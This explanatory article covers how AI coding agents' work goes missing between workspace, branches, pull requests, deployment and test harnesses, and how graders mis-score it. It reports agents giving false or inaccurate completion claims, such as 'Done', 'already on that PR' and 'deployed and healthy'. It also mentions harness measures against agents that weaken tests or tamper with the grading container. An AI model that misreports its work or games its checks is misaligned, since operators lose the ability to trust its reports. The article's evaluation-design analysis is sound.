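# AI agent work that exists but is not where evaluators and operators look

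## What it means for finished work to be out of view

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line, a browser or a programming interface. Sometimes an agent does its task correctly but leaves the result where nobody checks, so whoever judges the run records a failure. In a hypothetical example, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug that makes an online calendar show the wrong day. The agent corrects the code, saves the correction on a new branch (a parallel version of the project) and reports that the bug is gone. A script then tests only the main version, which still shows the wrong day, and records FAIL even though the correction on the branch works. People also make the opposite mistake of trusting a confident report or a success message and accepting work that never arrived.

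The correction is an *artifact*, something the agent produced. Files, database records and sent messages are also artifacts. The developer is the *operator*, the person or team who assigned the task and will use the result. The script is the *grader*, a role that a person or another AI model can also fill. A formal test also has a *harness*, the software that runs the agent on a task, collects what it produced and passes that to the grader. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls this software the "evaluation harness", which distinguishes it from the software that lets a model act as an agent.

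The *inspected state* is the part of the system that the grader or operator reads before deciding. It is usually much smaller than everything the agent leaves behind, and it differs from test to test. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares what the graders of five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) read. OSWorld's scripts read the final state of a virtual machine and its applications. WorkArena's scripts read records and fields in the business software ServiceNow, while AssistantBench's scripts only match the agent's answer against a reference answer. An AssistantBench agent that saved a perfect answer to a file but returned nothing would presumably score zero.

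The last term is the *delivery target*, the place and form in which the task requires the result, such as a named pull request or a file path. In a well-built test, the grader reads the delivery target. The calendar example doesn't specify exactly what the developer asked for, so it is unclear whether the grader did so there.

### Where a code change can be

Many programmers keep their code in Git, a program that tracks changes to files. A Git repository is a project's folder together with the history of every file in it. A change passes through several places between an agent's edit and a user's screen, and it can stop at any of them.

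The agent edits files in its *working directory*, which holds one version of the project as ordinary files. It then stages the changed files, which adds their current versions to the *staging area*, Git's list of what the next snapshot will contain. A *commit* stores that snapshot in the repository's history under a unique ID. Git's introductory manual explains that a commit takes each file as it stands in the staging area. If an agent stages a file, improves it further and commits without staging it again, the commit contains the older version. The manual also notes that committing needs no network. The snapshot goes into a database on the local disk, and nobody else receives it.

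The glossary of the code-hosting site GitHub defines a *branch* as a parallel version of a repository that does not affect the main one. New work usually starts from a default branch, often named "main", and commits on other branches leave it unchanged. A *worktree* is an extra working directory of the same repository, usually on its own branch, so that two agents can edit one project without overwriting each other's files. According to Git's manual page, the simplest form of the command that adds a worktree also creates a new branch named after the folder, so an agent can end up on a branch that nobody asked for. Its commits can still be found from the main directory because all worktrees share one history, but its uncommitted edits exist only in the worktree's folder.

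So far, all the work has been on one machine. A *remote* is a version of the repository on a server, and pushing means sending commits there. Git's *Remote Branches* explains that local branches do not synchronise automatically; the user has to push each one explicitly, and can push it to a remote branch with a different name. A local copy also keeps a bookmark for each remote branch, such as "origin/main", showing where that branch stood at the last contact with the server. Someone who reads the bookmark without fetching fresh data first can miss work pushed since then.

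On GitHub, a *fork* is a personal copy of another user's repository. A *pull request* is a proposal to *merge* one branch into another, that is, to apply the first branch's changes to the second. The proposed branch may be in a fork, so a project can have two copies on the server while the pull request shows changes from only one of them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pushed tested work to the main repository when the pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's fork. Even after a merge, users may not see the changes, because the *deployed version*, the one running, can be an older commit until a person or an automatic process releases the new one.

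The calendar fix got as far as a commit on a side branch. That may be enough if the operator wanted a commit to review. If the operator wanted visitors to see the right day, the fix still needs a merge and a release, and probably a push and a pull request first.

### Three questions about one run

The word "success" can refer to three separate facts about a run:

- **Existence:** does a correct artifact exist anywhere?
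- **Delivery:** did it reach the delivery target?
- **Credit:** did the grader record a PASS?

An agent cannot deliver a correct artifact that does not exist, so only six combinations of answers are possible. The table assumes that the operator stated the target.

| Correct artifact exists? | Reached the target? | Verdict | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | PASS | Right verdict |
| Yes | Yes | FAIL | False negative |
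| Yes | No | FAIL | Right verdict on delivery; undelivered work |
| Yes | No | PASS | False positive |
| No | No | FAIL | Right verdict |
| No | No | PASS | False positive |

A *false negative* is a FAIL verdict on a run that met the task's stated requirements, and a *false positive* is a PASS verdict on a run that did not. Both definitions refer to stated requirements because a verdict judged by the grader's own checks could never be wrong, and nobody else could check a verdict judged by the operator's private hopes. Dong and colleagues hold benchmark designers to the same standard, counting a checker as valid when it tests exactly what the task statement declares. In their audit of 150 recorded failures, they judged 15.3% of the FAIL verdicts wrong and used a separate label for broken tasks, such as one that no agent could complete in the environment provided. We learn little about the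 agent from a FAIL on a broken task, but it is not a false negative by this definition, because the run did not meet the requirements.

The table deliberately omits the *completion claim*, the agent's own statement that the task is done. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends its run by saying the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that task success and faithful reporting are distinct, since an agent can accurately report an unfinished task or misdescribe work that succeeded. The calendar agent's claim that the bug is gone is true on its branch, but the bug is still in main.

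Agents can also finish work without delivering it in other kinds of tasks. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that writes mathematical proofs by assigning work to several model calls and storing the results. In one run, none of the stored proofs is correct, while in another, the agent has stored a correct proof but submits a flawed revision. Both runs get the same final score. To tell them apart, someone has to keep the intermediate results and grade them separately, which is possible only for tasks where a partial result is clearly right or wrong.

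The proof agent picked the wrong artifact, whereas the calendar agent picked the right one but put it in the wrong place. This difference affects how much credit an agent deserves for having produced correct work. An agent that writes forty different patches may produce a correct one by luck and never recognise it. Finding that patch afterwards is some evidence of ability, but much weaker evidence than finding a fix the agent chose as its answer.

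### When correct work misses the target

Undelivered work probably causes the most confusion, because how to read the FAIL depends on the wording of the instruction.

Suppose the developer wrote, "Fix the wrong-day bug and commit the fix to main," and the agent committed the fix to another branch. FAIL is the right verdict on delivery, because the developer asked for the fix on main and anyone who runs main still sees the wrong day. But the FAIL is weak evidence that the agent can't fix such bugs, and checking the other branch would show that it fixed this one.

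Leaving work in the wrong place is more than a clerical failure. Putting it where the operator asked is also a skill, and if an agent gets this wrong in one run out of five, someone has to find and collect the misplaced branches. An agent that leaves good fixes on the wrong branch may need only a clearer instruction or a check before it stops, whereas one that cannot find the faulty line may need a stronger model or more time.

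Now suppose the developer wrote only "Fix the wrong-day bug." The agent did what the instruction asked, but the grader tests main because the test's author assumed the fix would be there, so the FAIL may be wrong. Anthropic reports the same flaw from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A task may ask for a script without giving a file path while the tests expect it at a particular path, so an agent can fail "through no fault of its own". Anthropic advises making everything the grader checks clear from the task description.

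Finished work can be out of view because of its form as well as its location. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, a project that converted more than 80 benchmarks to a common format, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a programming task whose tests required log messages in a format the instruction never specified. A correct solution that worded its log messages differently would fail.

An AI judge can even invent a requirement about where the work must be. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of AI judges that can run their own checks, describes a judge that confirmed an agent had classified all nine files correctly. The judge then noticed that the agent had worked in a directory with "backup" in its name, guessed that the verifier "likely" checks a different directory, and concluded that the task would fail.

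A doubtful FAIL may still be right, because many instructions rely on unstated conventions. Some teams expect finished work on main, while others forbid changes to main without a pull request. Anthropic suggests that a task is clear enough if two experts in the field, working independently, would reach the same verdict. If both would look only on main, the FAIL seems fair even though the instruction didn't mention main. If one would accept a branch, which many developers would prefer because it leaves main unchanged, the FAIL mostly reflects an ambiguous instruction.

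The definition based on stated requirements is stricter than the two-expert test. Under it, a FAIL is a false negative whenever a correct artifact is somewhere the instruction allowed. A contribution guide that the operator told the agent to follow counts as part of the instruction, but an unwritten habit does not. This will sometimes be hard on a grader who relied on a sensible custom, but a third party can check a written requirement months later.

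### One set of runs, three success rates

The numbers below are invented. An operator gives an agent 100 bug-fixing tasks, each with an explicit instruction to commit the fix to main.

| | PASS | FAIL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fix, on main | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Correct fix, left elsewhere | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| No correct fix | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| **Total** | **55** | **45** | **100** |

The 10 false negatives might come from tests that require particular wording in a log. The 2 passes for fixes left elsewhere might come from a reviewer who followed a link in the agent's report and never opened main. The 3 passes with no correct fix might come from tests too weak to catch the bug.

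The agent produced a correct fix in 80% of runs, delivered it in 60%, and received a PASS in 55%. The 80% matters most to a researcher who wants to know whether the agent can fix bugs, and the 60% to an operator who plans to leave it unattended. A leaderboard would show the 55% pass rate.

The five-point gap between the delivery rate and the PASS rate understates how often the grader was wrong. It made 15 mistakes, but its 5 false positives offset half of its 10 false negatives. With 10 of each, the two rates would have matched despite 20 wrong verdicts.

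The 45 FAILs are also a mixture, and only 17 of them (38%) come from runs with no correct fix. The 10 false negatives make up 22% of the FAILs but 17% of the 60 runs that met the requirements, so a quoted error rate means little without its denominator. Dong and colleagues started from recorded failures, so their audit estimates a share of FAILs and does not measure false positives.

Finally, if the instructions had not included "commit the fix to main" and no other written rule fixed the location, the 20 fixes left elsewhere would have met all the operator's stated requirements. With the same runs and verdicts, the number of runs that met the requirements would rise from 60 to 80. False negatives would rise from 10 to 28, which is 62% of all FAILs, and false positives would fall from 5 to 3. The PASS rate would still be 55%, so nobody could tell from it alone whether the agent had received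 that instruction.

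## Where code changes stop between an agent's workspace and the main branch

Who can see an agent's code change depends on how far it has moved toward production, the live version of the product. A developer who opens the agent's folder and a tester who downloads main can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same work. The table follows a change meant for main and then production, and each row describes a change that got no further than that stage.

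| Last place reached | What can hold it there | Who sees it, and who doesn't | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited file | The agent never commits it, or the project's rules tell Git to ignore it | Anyone who opens that folder; nobody who reads only commits | `git status --ignored`, `git diff` |
| Staging area | The agent stages the file but doesn't commit | Anyone who opens that folder; nobody who reads only commits | `git diff --cached` |
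| Commit on a local branch | The agent never pushes | Anyone who uses that repository on that machine; nobody who reads the server | `git log --branches --not --remotes` |
| Branch on a server | Nobody opens a pull request, or the open one tracks another branch | Anyone who selects that branch; nobody who reads only main or the pull request | The server's list of branches, `git ls-remote` |
| Pull request | Nobody merges it | Reviewers; nobody who downloads main | The pull request's page |
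| Main | Nobody releases it, or the release fails | Developers with a fresh copy of main; not the product's users | The ID of the commit running in production |
| Production | A setting keeps the new code switched off | Developers who read the code; not the product's users | The product's settings |

Each command in the last column has a narrow scope, and people easily read too much into its output. Plain `git diff` compares the files in the folder with the staging area, so it omits edits the agent has already staged and new files that Git isn't tracking. `git status` does list new files, but it hides any that match the project's ignore rules unless the user adds `--ignored`. Projects commonly ignore logs, build output and local settings. If an agent writes a report into an ignored folder, it can stage every change Git lists, commit and push, and the report will still exist only on the agent's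 machine.

Checking whether main contains a commit can also mislead. The command `git merge-base --is-ancestor` tests whether one commit is part of another's history. But GitHub lets a project "squash" a pull request when merging it, combining its commits into one with a new ID. Main then contains the agent's change but not its original commit, and someone who searches for the old ID will wrongly conclude that the work is missing. Comparing the contents of the files avoids this mistake.

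The operator's own copy may also be out of date. Yang and colleagues traced a case in which an agent had reported the wrong number of pending to-do items. The agent corrected the number in a project file through a pull request, but the user's folder still held the old number until the user pulled the updated main branch.

### A merge commit in the wrong repository

The same study examined reports that users challenged and agents then corrected. In three more of its cases, code changes stopped at points listed in different rows of the table.

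In case r6748, the misdirected push mentioned earlier, the user wanted an agent to update an existing pull request. The agent merged the necessary changes, creating a merge commit (a commit that joins two lines of work). It ran 225 tests, which all passed, then pushed a branch and reported "Done." The user objected because the pull request still showed conflicts, places where Git could not combine the two branches automatically.

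The agent had created a new branch, with a prefix in its name, in the main repository instead of updating the one in the contributor's fork. It took several steps to find this out and repair it:

1. The agent inspected which remote branch its local branch was tracking, and which commit was the pull request's *head*, the latest commit on the proposed branch.
2. It pushed again, this time using the branch name that the pull request expected. The head didn't move.
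3. It discovered that it had been pushing to the main repository instead of the contributor's fork.
4. It added the fork as a remote, fetched the relevant reference from it and pushed the merge commit there.
5. It checked the pull request again. The head was now the merge commit, and the conflicts were gone.

The second step is an easy mistake to make because a branch name is unique only within one repository. The main repository and the fork can each have a branch with the same name and different contents, and Git reports a successful push to either one. GitHub's pull request page shows which fork and branch the changes come from, and `git remote -v` lists the remote repositories configured in the local copy. In this case the fork wasn't on that list until the agent added it.

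The 225 tests did not help find the error because they ran on the agent's local files. They would have passed wherever the agent pushed the result, or if it had pushed nothing. Until the repair, anyone browsing the main repository's branches could find the finished merge, but the contributor and the reviewers saw an unresolved pull request.

### A fix that came after the merge

In case r4055, an agent fixed a project's release workflow, the automated steps that publish a new version. It pushed the fix and told the user that it was "already on that PR". But that pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix.

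A merge includes only the commits on the branch at that moment, so commits pushed later don't reach main. Someone who opened the branch would therefore find the fix, even though publishing a release from main would still run the faulty workflow. After a `git fetch`, `git log origin/main..<branch>` lists the commits that are on the branch but not on main. The pull request's page also shows when it merged. The usual way to get such a fix into main is a second pull request.

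The agent in r4055 pushed to the branch that had belonged to the right pull request, which probably made its statement more convincing than if it had pushed to an unfamiliar branch. For this reason, Yang and colleagues classify the two errors differently, counting r6748 as unfinished work reported as complete and r4055 as real work credited to the wrong version of an artifact.

### A healthy service running an old commit

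Case r4587 concerns the last stage, deployment. An agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The deployment system did return a healthy result, but it was for an older commit. Later checks found that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started.

A health check usually tests whether a service is running and responding properly. The old version can pass while the new one is waiting to go live, so a healthy result right after a push is weak evidence that users have the fix. In this case, the fix was in the repository, but users still had the bug. The result the agent relied on also included the commit ID, which would have been much better evidence.

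All three cases involved real work and a successful push. They show that changes get lost at these points, but cases that start from user complaints can't show how often.

### Why parallel agents use worktrees

Changes can also go missing much earlier, in the folder where the agent edits. Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes giving each session its own worktree, a separate working folder, so that one can build a feature while another fixes a bug. Separate worktrees prevent agents from overwriting each other's files and stop one agent's half-finished edit from breaking another's tests.

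Giving an agent its own Git worktree tends to keep its work off main. By default, Git won't check out the same branch in two worktrees at once. If the operator has main checked out in the usual folder, the agent's worktree has to use something else, normally a new branch. An operator who then tests the usual folder sees the old code, even if the agent has finished and committed everything. `git worktree list` prints the location of every worktree and the branch checked out in it.

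Claude Code names worktree folders and branches by a fixed pattern. For example, starting it with the option `--worktree feature-auth` creates the folder `.claude/worktrees/feature-auth` and the branch `worktree-feature-auth`. When the session ends without changes, Claude Code deletes both. If there are changes, it asks the user whether to keep or remove the worktree. Removing it discards the work, so a user who assumes that the changes are already in main could easily delete them by mistake.

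A worktree also starts without the files that Git ignores, such as a local settings file with passwords for a test database. A program that works in the operator's folder may therefore fail in the agent's worktree. Copying the settings across may fix it, so the failure doesn't necessarily mean that the agent's change is wrong.

### Faults that move or hide changes

Worktrees protect parallel work only while each agent stays in its own worktree. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has acknowledged two related bugs. Agents can lose track of their worktree and switch back to the main directory. When a user working in a worktree mentions a file with the @ symbol, the agent's edits can go to main's copy of the file.

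An agent assigned to a worktree may edit files in the main directory instead. An operator who reviews the worktree's branch then finds little or nothing, and the unexpected edits in the main directory may be mixed with the operator's own unfinished changes. The agent may not notice, because tests it runs in the main directory will pass if the code is correct. Running `git status` in both directories shows where the edits went.

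In *Stopped pushing to main branch on GitHub*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user of the web version reports connecting a new chat to main, giving it instructions and deploying the project through the hosting service Vercel, but seeing no changes on the site. The user then found that Cursor had been creating a new branch and pushing the work there. When the user asked it to push to main, the agent said it had, but GitHub showed no pushes to main that day.

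The post describes two separate problems. The product may have been designed to create a branch, and many teams would want that, but this user didn't know about the branch and kept looking at a site without the changes. If the account is accurate, the agent's later statement about main was false. The post includes no session log, so it's unclear whether the agent tried to push and failed or never tried.

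A change can be in the right folder and still not appear in a coding tool's review pane. In *Codex shows no diffs when files edited by python script*, Mattzq reports that agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, said they had changed files while the tool displayed no changes. The agents had edited the files with short Python scripts instead of Codex's editing command. Mattzq guessed that the review pane shows only changes made with that command. Both the desktop application and the command-line version had the problem.

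Someone who trusts an empty review pane will conclude that the agent did nothing and lied about it. Git detects edits by reading the files, so it doesn't matter which program made them. Another user in the discussion pointed out that if `git diff` shows the edits and Codex doesn't, the fault is probably in the display. A later reply, signed Simar and apparently from OpenAI staff, advised running `git status` and `git diff` in the same worktree that Codex had used, and `git diff --cached` for staged changes. It also suggested checking both the "Staged" and "Unstaged" views, since an edit appears in the one that matches its state. Mattzq built a workaround that compared files before and after each script ran, then dropped it and went back to Git.

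These reports show that the faults occur, or did in the versions people were using, but not how often, because they include no count of the sessions that went well. Cursor's acknowledgement is fairly strong evidence that its worktree fault was real, but the only evidence for the false statement about pushing to main is one user's description. OpenAI's tool had already received fixes for some blank displays when Simar asked Mattzq to test whether the problem remained.

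### Where agents leave their work by default

Even when nothing goes wrong, coding agents differ in how far they move a change toward the main branch. An agent running on the operator's own computer normally edits files in the folder where the operator started it, so its work begins as uncommitted edits.

A cloud agent works on a company's server, where the operator usually can't browse its folder like a local one, so the agent has to send its work somewhere. Yang and colleagues, citing GitHub's documentation for its Copilot cloud agent and OpenAI's for the cloud version of Codex, write that such agents deliver changes and pull requests for people to review. The Cursor user's experience fits this pattern: the work was on a new branch on the server, and main was unchanged.

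| Way of working | Where the result normally is | What someone checking a fresh copy of main would see |
|---|---|---|
| Local agent in the operator's folder | Uncommitted edits in that folder | The old code |
| Local agent in a worktree | Edits or commits in a separate folder and branch | The old code |
| Cloud agent | A set of changes or a pull request awaiting review | The old code |

All three defaults leave main unchanged, which is reasonable if a person is supposed to review the work first. But a check that works for one default may fail for another. A script that runs the files in the operator's folder will find a local agent's fix for the calendar bug, but it will miss the fix if the agent used a worktree or ran in the cloud. An operator who switches from one kind of agent to another may therefore see the success rate fall even though the code is just as good.

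Some systems do send work straight to main. One of them produced an unusually public argument about whether a piece of software worked.

### FastRender and the choice of commit

On 14 January 2026, Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* announced FastRender, an experimental web browser that Cursor had built using cooperating AI agents. The agents had run for close to a week and written over a million lines of code, with hundreds of them pushing to the same branch. The announcement showed the browser displaying web pages and linked to the code on GitHub, but it didn't identify the commit used for the demonstration. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works". His post drew more than 6 million views, according to Goldman's *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026).

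People who followed the link and downloaded the main branch got code that would not compile into a runnable program. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) reported 34 errors and 94 warnings. embedding-shapes then ran `cargo check`, which looks for compile errors in Rust code without building the whole program, on each of the last 100 commits, and all of them failed. Automatic tests on the main branch were also failing, and recent pull requests had been merged despite failing tests.

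The state of main then changed quickly:

- **16 January:** The critic reported, in a Hacker News discussion that opens with a comment by pavlov, that a newer commit passed `cargo check`. Its ID begins with 526e0846, and its timestamp is 02:15 Pacific time that day.
- **Soon afterwards:** Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, wrote on Hacker News as wilsonzlin that a newer snapshot now on main resolved the problems with builds and automatic tests. In another comment, wilsonzlin acknowledged that there had been "some build errors". The project's front page, wilsonzlin's *FastRender*, came to include build instructions and a warning that the code might not be stable.
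- **19 January:** Willison (2026), in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed those instructions on a Mac and got a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly correct, with badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Willison's own site was readable but repeated a closing quotation mark several times.
- **23 January:** Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, published an interview in which Lin demonstrated the browser. It loaded a GitHub page, Wikipedia and CNN, all usable but a little slow.

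The project kept one part of its code as a Git submodule, which is a link to another repository. A plain download leaves a submodule's folder empty, and the build instructions included a separate command to download that code. Someone who skipped the command would have had an incomplete copy of a version that worked for Willison.

It is harder to establish whether FastRender compiled before 16 January. In a Hacker News discussion that lumpa started, Willison wrote that the project could build "the whole time", that the agents were constantly compiling it, and that people had misread the failing automatic tests. That conflicts with the critic's commit-by-commit check and Lin's admission of build errors. The critic's evidence seems stronger for main itself, because the critic ran the compiler on specific commits and published the output. The first build Willison described was on 19 January,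 after the repairs.

Both accounts could still be partly right, because the agents weren't all working on main's files. *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's later description of the system, explains that each worker had its own copy of the repository. Suppose one agent renames a function while another writes new code that calls it by its old name. Each copy compiles, and Git can merge the two changes without reporting a conflict if they affect different lines, but the merged code fails. The agents could therefore have seen successful builds in their own copies while main was broken.

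Cursor deliberately tolerated a small, steady rate of errors in its agents' commits and let other agents repair them. Lin writes that when the system required every commit to be correct, one small mistake could stop everything while many agents rushed to fix it. Lin told Willison that agents usually fixed an error within a few commits.

Main can fail 100 times in a row even if each error is fixed quickly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that agents introduce an error every two commits and each error lasts for five commits. The average version then contains two or three errors, so most versions fail to compile. Lin allows for this, describing the code as "perhaps rarely completely clean", and concludes that such a system needs a separate "green" branch, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot and fixes the remaining errors before release. No such branch was available to people who visited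 the repository in mid-January.

The evidence also didn't support the critic's suggestion that FastRender had seemingly never been able to build. The check covered 100 commits, which is six minutes of work at the peak rate Lin reports of about 1,000 commits an hour. That was roughly one in 300 of the nearly 30,000 commits the project had by the time of Willison's interview. Cursor's screenshots presumably came from some version that ran. One participant in the discussion under pavlov's comment believed that the code had compiled about an hour before the announcement, but had pieced this together from other threads and kept no notes. Another reportedly got it running after two hours of fixing errors, which is evidence that the code could be repaired but not that the published version worked.

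It seems that a partly working browser existed when Cursor announced it, but that the public repository didn't provide it until about two days later. The critic proposed that a browser should at least compile and display a trivial web page. The version people could download on the morning of the critic's test failed that standard, while the version Willison built on 19 January met it. If the announcement had named a working commit, readers could have tested the demonstrated version instead of whatever the agents had pushed most recently.

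Some complaints about the project remain even when the right commit is examined. Critics disputed the description "from scratch" because the browser used existing libraries for some tasks, including part of page layout. They also asked whether agents or people had made the final repairs. The commit records list several usernames and credit one of the repairs to Cursor's agent, but Git records whatever name the user has configured, so these entries are weak evidence of who did the work.

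The agents had also been writing an engine to run JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. But JavaScript was off when Lin demonstrated the browser to Willison, because an agent had put the unfinished engine behind a feature flag, a setting that enables or disables part of a program. Someone who only used the browser would have concluded that it had no JavaScript support, even though the engine's code was on main.

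## How test harnesses collect the code and files they grade

By the time an agent stops, it may have edited files, installed packages and started a server. The harness grades only what it collects from this work. If the harness doesn't collect something a correct fix depends on, the fix can fail and get the same score as no fix.

Two of the three methods compared in the table use a *container*, an isolated environment with its own files and programs that a harness can create for one run and delete afterwards.

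| Method | What the grader receives | What the method drops |
|---|---|---|
| Extract a patch and apply it to a fresh copy of the project | The file changes in the patch | Changes the extraction command misses, files outside the project, installed packages, running services |
| Run the tests in the agent's own container | The whole container | Nothing, though the tests may read only a few paths |
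| Copy listed files to a second container | The listed files | Unlisted files, installed packages, running services |

### Extracting a patch

A *patch* is a text file that lists which lines to add to and remove from each file. In SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports on GitHub, the agent gets a bug report and a copy of the project from before the fix, and submits a patch. The grader applies the patch to the original version and runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, point out that this evaluation examines only the final patch, although agents routinely run their own tests while working.

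A patch records only changes to a project's files, so it leaves out anything else the agent did. Suppose the calendar bug comes from an outdated date library, and the agent fixes it by installing a newer version. The calendar now works in the agent's environment, but the patch is empty. To deliver this fix, the agent would also have to change the file that lists the project's dependencies, and the grader would have to install the new version from that list.

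Xu and Wu met a related problem when they studied whether the tests that agents write while working can detect the bug at hand. They copied each agent's test files, without the rest of its changes, onto the original buggy code and ran them there. But a test that calls a function the agent has just added fails on the old code because the function is missing, whether or not the test would have detected the bug. Xu and Wu put such results in a separate category, "not comparable", which a harness that records only PASS or FAIL doesn't have.

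### What each Git command collects

The contents of a patch depend on the command that extracts it. Suppose the calendar agent fixes the bug by editing `dates.py` and creating a second file, `timezones.py`, which `dates.py` imports. It then commits both:

```
git add dates.py timezones.py
git commit -m "Fix wrong-day bug"
```

Before the agent started, the harness saved the ID of the latest commit as `START`. At first, `START` matched *HEAD*, Git's name for the latest commit on the current branch, but HEAD moved forward when the agent made a commit.

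The table shows what five commands would collect from this run and from two others in which the agent made the same changes but handled the commit differently. Each entry assumes the harness runs only that command, because `git add -A` changes the staging area and so affects any command that follows.

| Command | What it compares | Agent committed both files | Agent committed and staged nothing | Agent committed only `dates.py` |
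|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git diff` | Folder with staging area | Nothing | `dates.py` | Nothing |
| `git diff HEAD` | Folder with latest commit | Nothing | `dates.py` | Nothing |
| `git add -A`, then `git diff --cached` | Staging area with latest commit | Nothing | Both files | `timezones.py` |
| `git diff $START` | Folder with starting commit | Both files | `dates.py` | `dates.py` |
| `git add -A`, then `git diff --cached $START` | Staging area with starting commit | Both files | Both files | Both files |

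When the agent commits both files, the first three commands produce an empty patch because the latest commit already contains the fix. The grader then tests the original code and records FAIL. The diff against the starting commit collects both files.

That diff is less reliable when the agent commits nothing, because it omits the untracked `timezones.py`. The patch would contain a `dates.py` that imports a missing file, so the calendar might crash instead of showing the wrong day. Running `git add -A` first avoids this because it stages new files too.

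The partial commit is probably the hardest to diagnose. If the harness stages everything and compares it with HEAD, the patch contains only `timezones.py`. The patch applies without an error but leaves the bug in place, so the run looks like a poor attempt at a fix.

Staging everything and comparing it with the starting commit works in all three runs, but it can still miss things:

- **Ignored files:** `git add -A` skips them.
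- **Binary files:** For an image or a compiled program, a plain diff records only that the file changed. The harness needs the `--binary` option to get a patch it can apply.
- **Other branches:** If the agent commits the fix to a new branch and then switches back to main, the folder contains the old code and all five commands return nothing.

A harness that runs `git add -A` can also collect too much, because the command picks up any notes, test scripts and downloads that the agent left in the folder.

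A harness could instead clone the agent's repository onto a grading machine. This would miss any uncommitted work, because a clone copies only commits. A comparison with HEAD has the opposite problem, since it misses work the agent has already committed. An agent that doesn't know which method the harness uses can't tell whether to commit, so the instruction should specify this or the harness should handle both cases.

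### Restoring test files before grading

A harness can avoid patch extraction by running the tests in the folder where the agent worked. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, built one that does this. They were comparing the cost of giving coding agents different sets of tools, and part of their experiment used 100 SWE-bench tasks. Their agents could write files anywhere in the project, including where the hidden tests would go, so the harness cleans up before it grades:

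1. Before the run, it replaces the project's history with a single commit, so that the agent can't look up the real fix.
2. After the agent's process ends, it takes each existing file that the hidden tests will change and restores it from HEAD, discarding the agent's edits.
3. It deletes any file that the agent created at a path where the hidden tests will add one.
4. It applies the hidden tests as a patch. If that fails, it records FAIL and gives a conflict with the agent's edits as the reason.
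5. It checks that the test program can find the hidden tests. If the program finds none, the harness records FAIL.

The restoration stops an agent from passing by weakening an existing test. It also prevents some wrong FAILs. Without the third step, a correct fix could fail if the calendar agent wrote its own `test_timezones.py` and the hidden tests included a file with the same name. The last step prevents a wrong PASS, because a test program may report success when it finds no tests.

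The same rules can produce false negatives. When the hidden tests can't be applied, the harness records a FAIL without testing the fix, which may be correct. Yang, Yu and Desell attribute nearly all such cases to files that the harness couldn't safely remove. They describe their approach as more conservative than the standard one, which is true for false positives, since a run can't pass on an untrusted folder. Xu and Wu's separate category seems better for runs whose fixes were never tested. The harness does record a reason, so a researcher could count these FAILs separately or inspect them by hand.

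Deleting files is usually harmless, because the agent's extra tests aren't part of the fix. But it could break the fix if the fix depends on code the agent put in one of those files, such as a helper shared between the program and its tests.

If the agent commits its edits to a test file, restoring the file from HEAD brings back the agent's version. The hidden tests might then fail to apply, or they might apply but leave in place a test that the agent had weakened. Restoring the file from the starting commit would avoid both problems.

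The harness also has a time limit. When the agent exceeds it, the harness stops the agent and every process the agent started, then records FAIL, even if the folder already contains a working fix. Whether that verdict is a false negative depends on whether the task stated the limit.

### Testing inside the agent's container

Harbor, a harness from the team behind Terminal-Bench, normally grades in the container where the agent worked. According to Harbor's *Task Structure*, Harbor copies the task's tests into the folder `/tests` and runs a script there. The script writes a number to `/logs/verifier/reward.txt`, usually 1 for success or 0 for failure, and Harbor reads the result from that file.

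This method loses the least work because packages the agent installed and files outside the project are still there, and the tests can inspect a service that is still running. If the calendar agent had fixed the bug by upgrading the date library, the fix would probably pass here but would produce an empty patch on SWE-bench.

Files still have to be where the tests check for them. Harbor's simplest example task checks for a file at `/app/hello.txt`. An agent that wrote the right text to `hello.txt` in another folder would fail, even though the file was in the same container as the grader. A test script that uses relative paths can also check the wrong place, because those paths depend on the folder the script runs from. Harbor therefore recommends absolute paths.

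Sharing a container has two other disadvantages. Test scripts often download the software they need when grading starts, so a network fault can make a good run fail. The agent has also had control of the machine where its work will be graded, so it could, for example, replace a program the test script relies on. Terminal-Bench moved to separate containers in version 3.0, a set of 74 tasks, partly to block this kind of cheating.

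### Copying listed files to a second container

Harbor (2026) introduced separate grading in May. The task's author lists the files to keep in a configuration file, as in this example:

```
artifacts = ["/tmp/answer.json"]

[verifier]
environment_mode = "separate"
```

When the agent finishes, Harbor downloads the listed files and stops the agent's container. It then starts a new container for the grader and puts each file at its original path. Everything else in the agent's container is lost. Harbor warns that the grader can't see running processes and that tasks must write anything the grader needs to a listed path.

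Harbor's *convert-separate-verifier*, a set of instructions for coding agents that convert Terminal-Bench 3 tasks to this method, describes the losses in more detail. It is based on tests with version 0.7.1, so later versions may behave differently.

A grader that runs the agent's code needs the same packages the agent installed. The conversion instructions therefore add a sentence to the task telling the agent to list its Python packages in `/app/requirements.txt`, and sometimes another for system packages. A FAIL caused by unlisted packages is correct only if the task included this instruction; otherwise it is a false negative.

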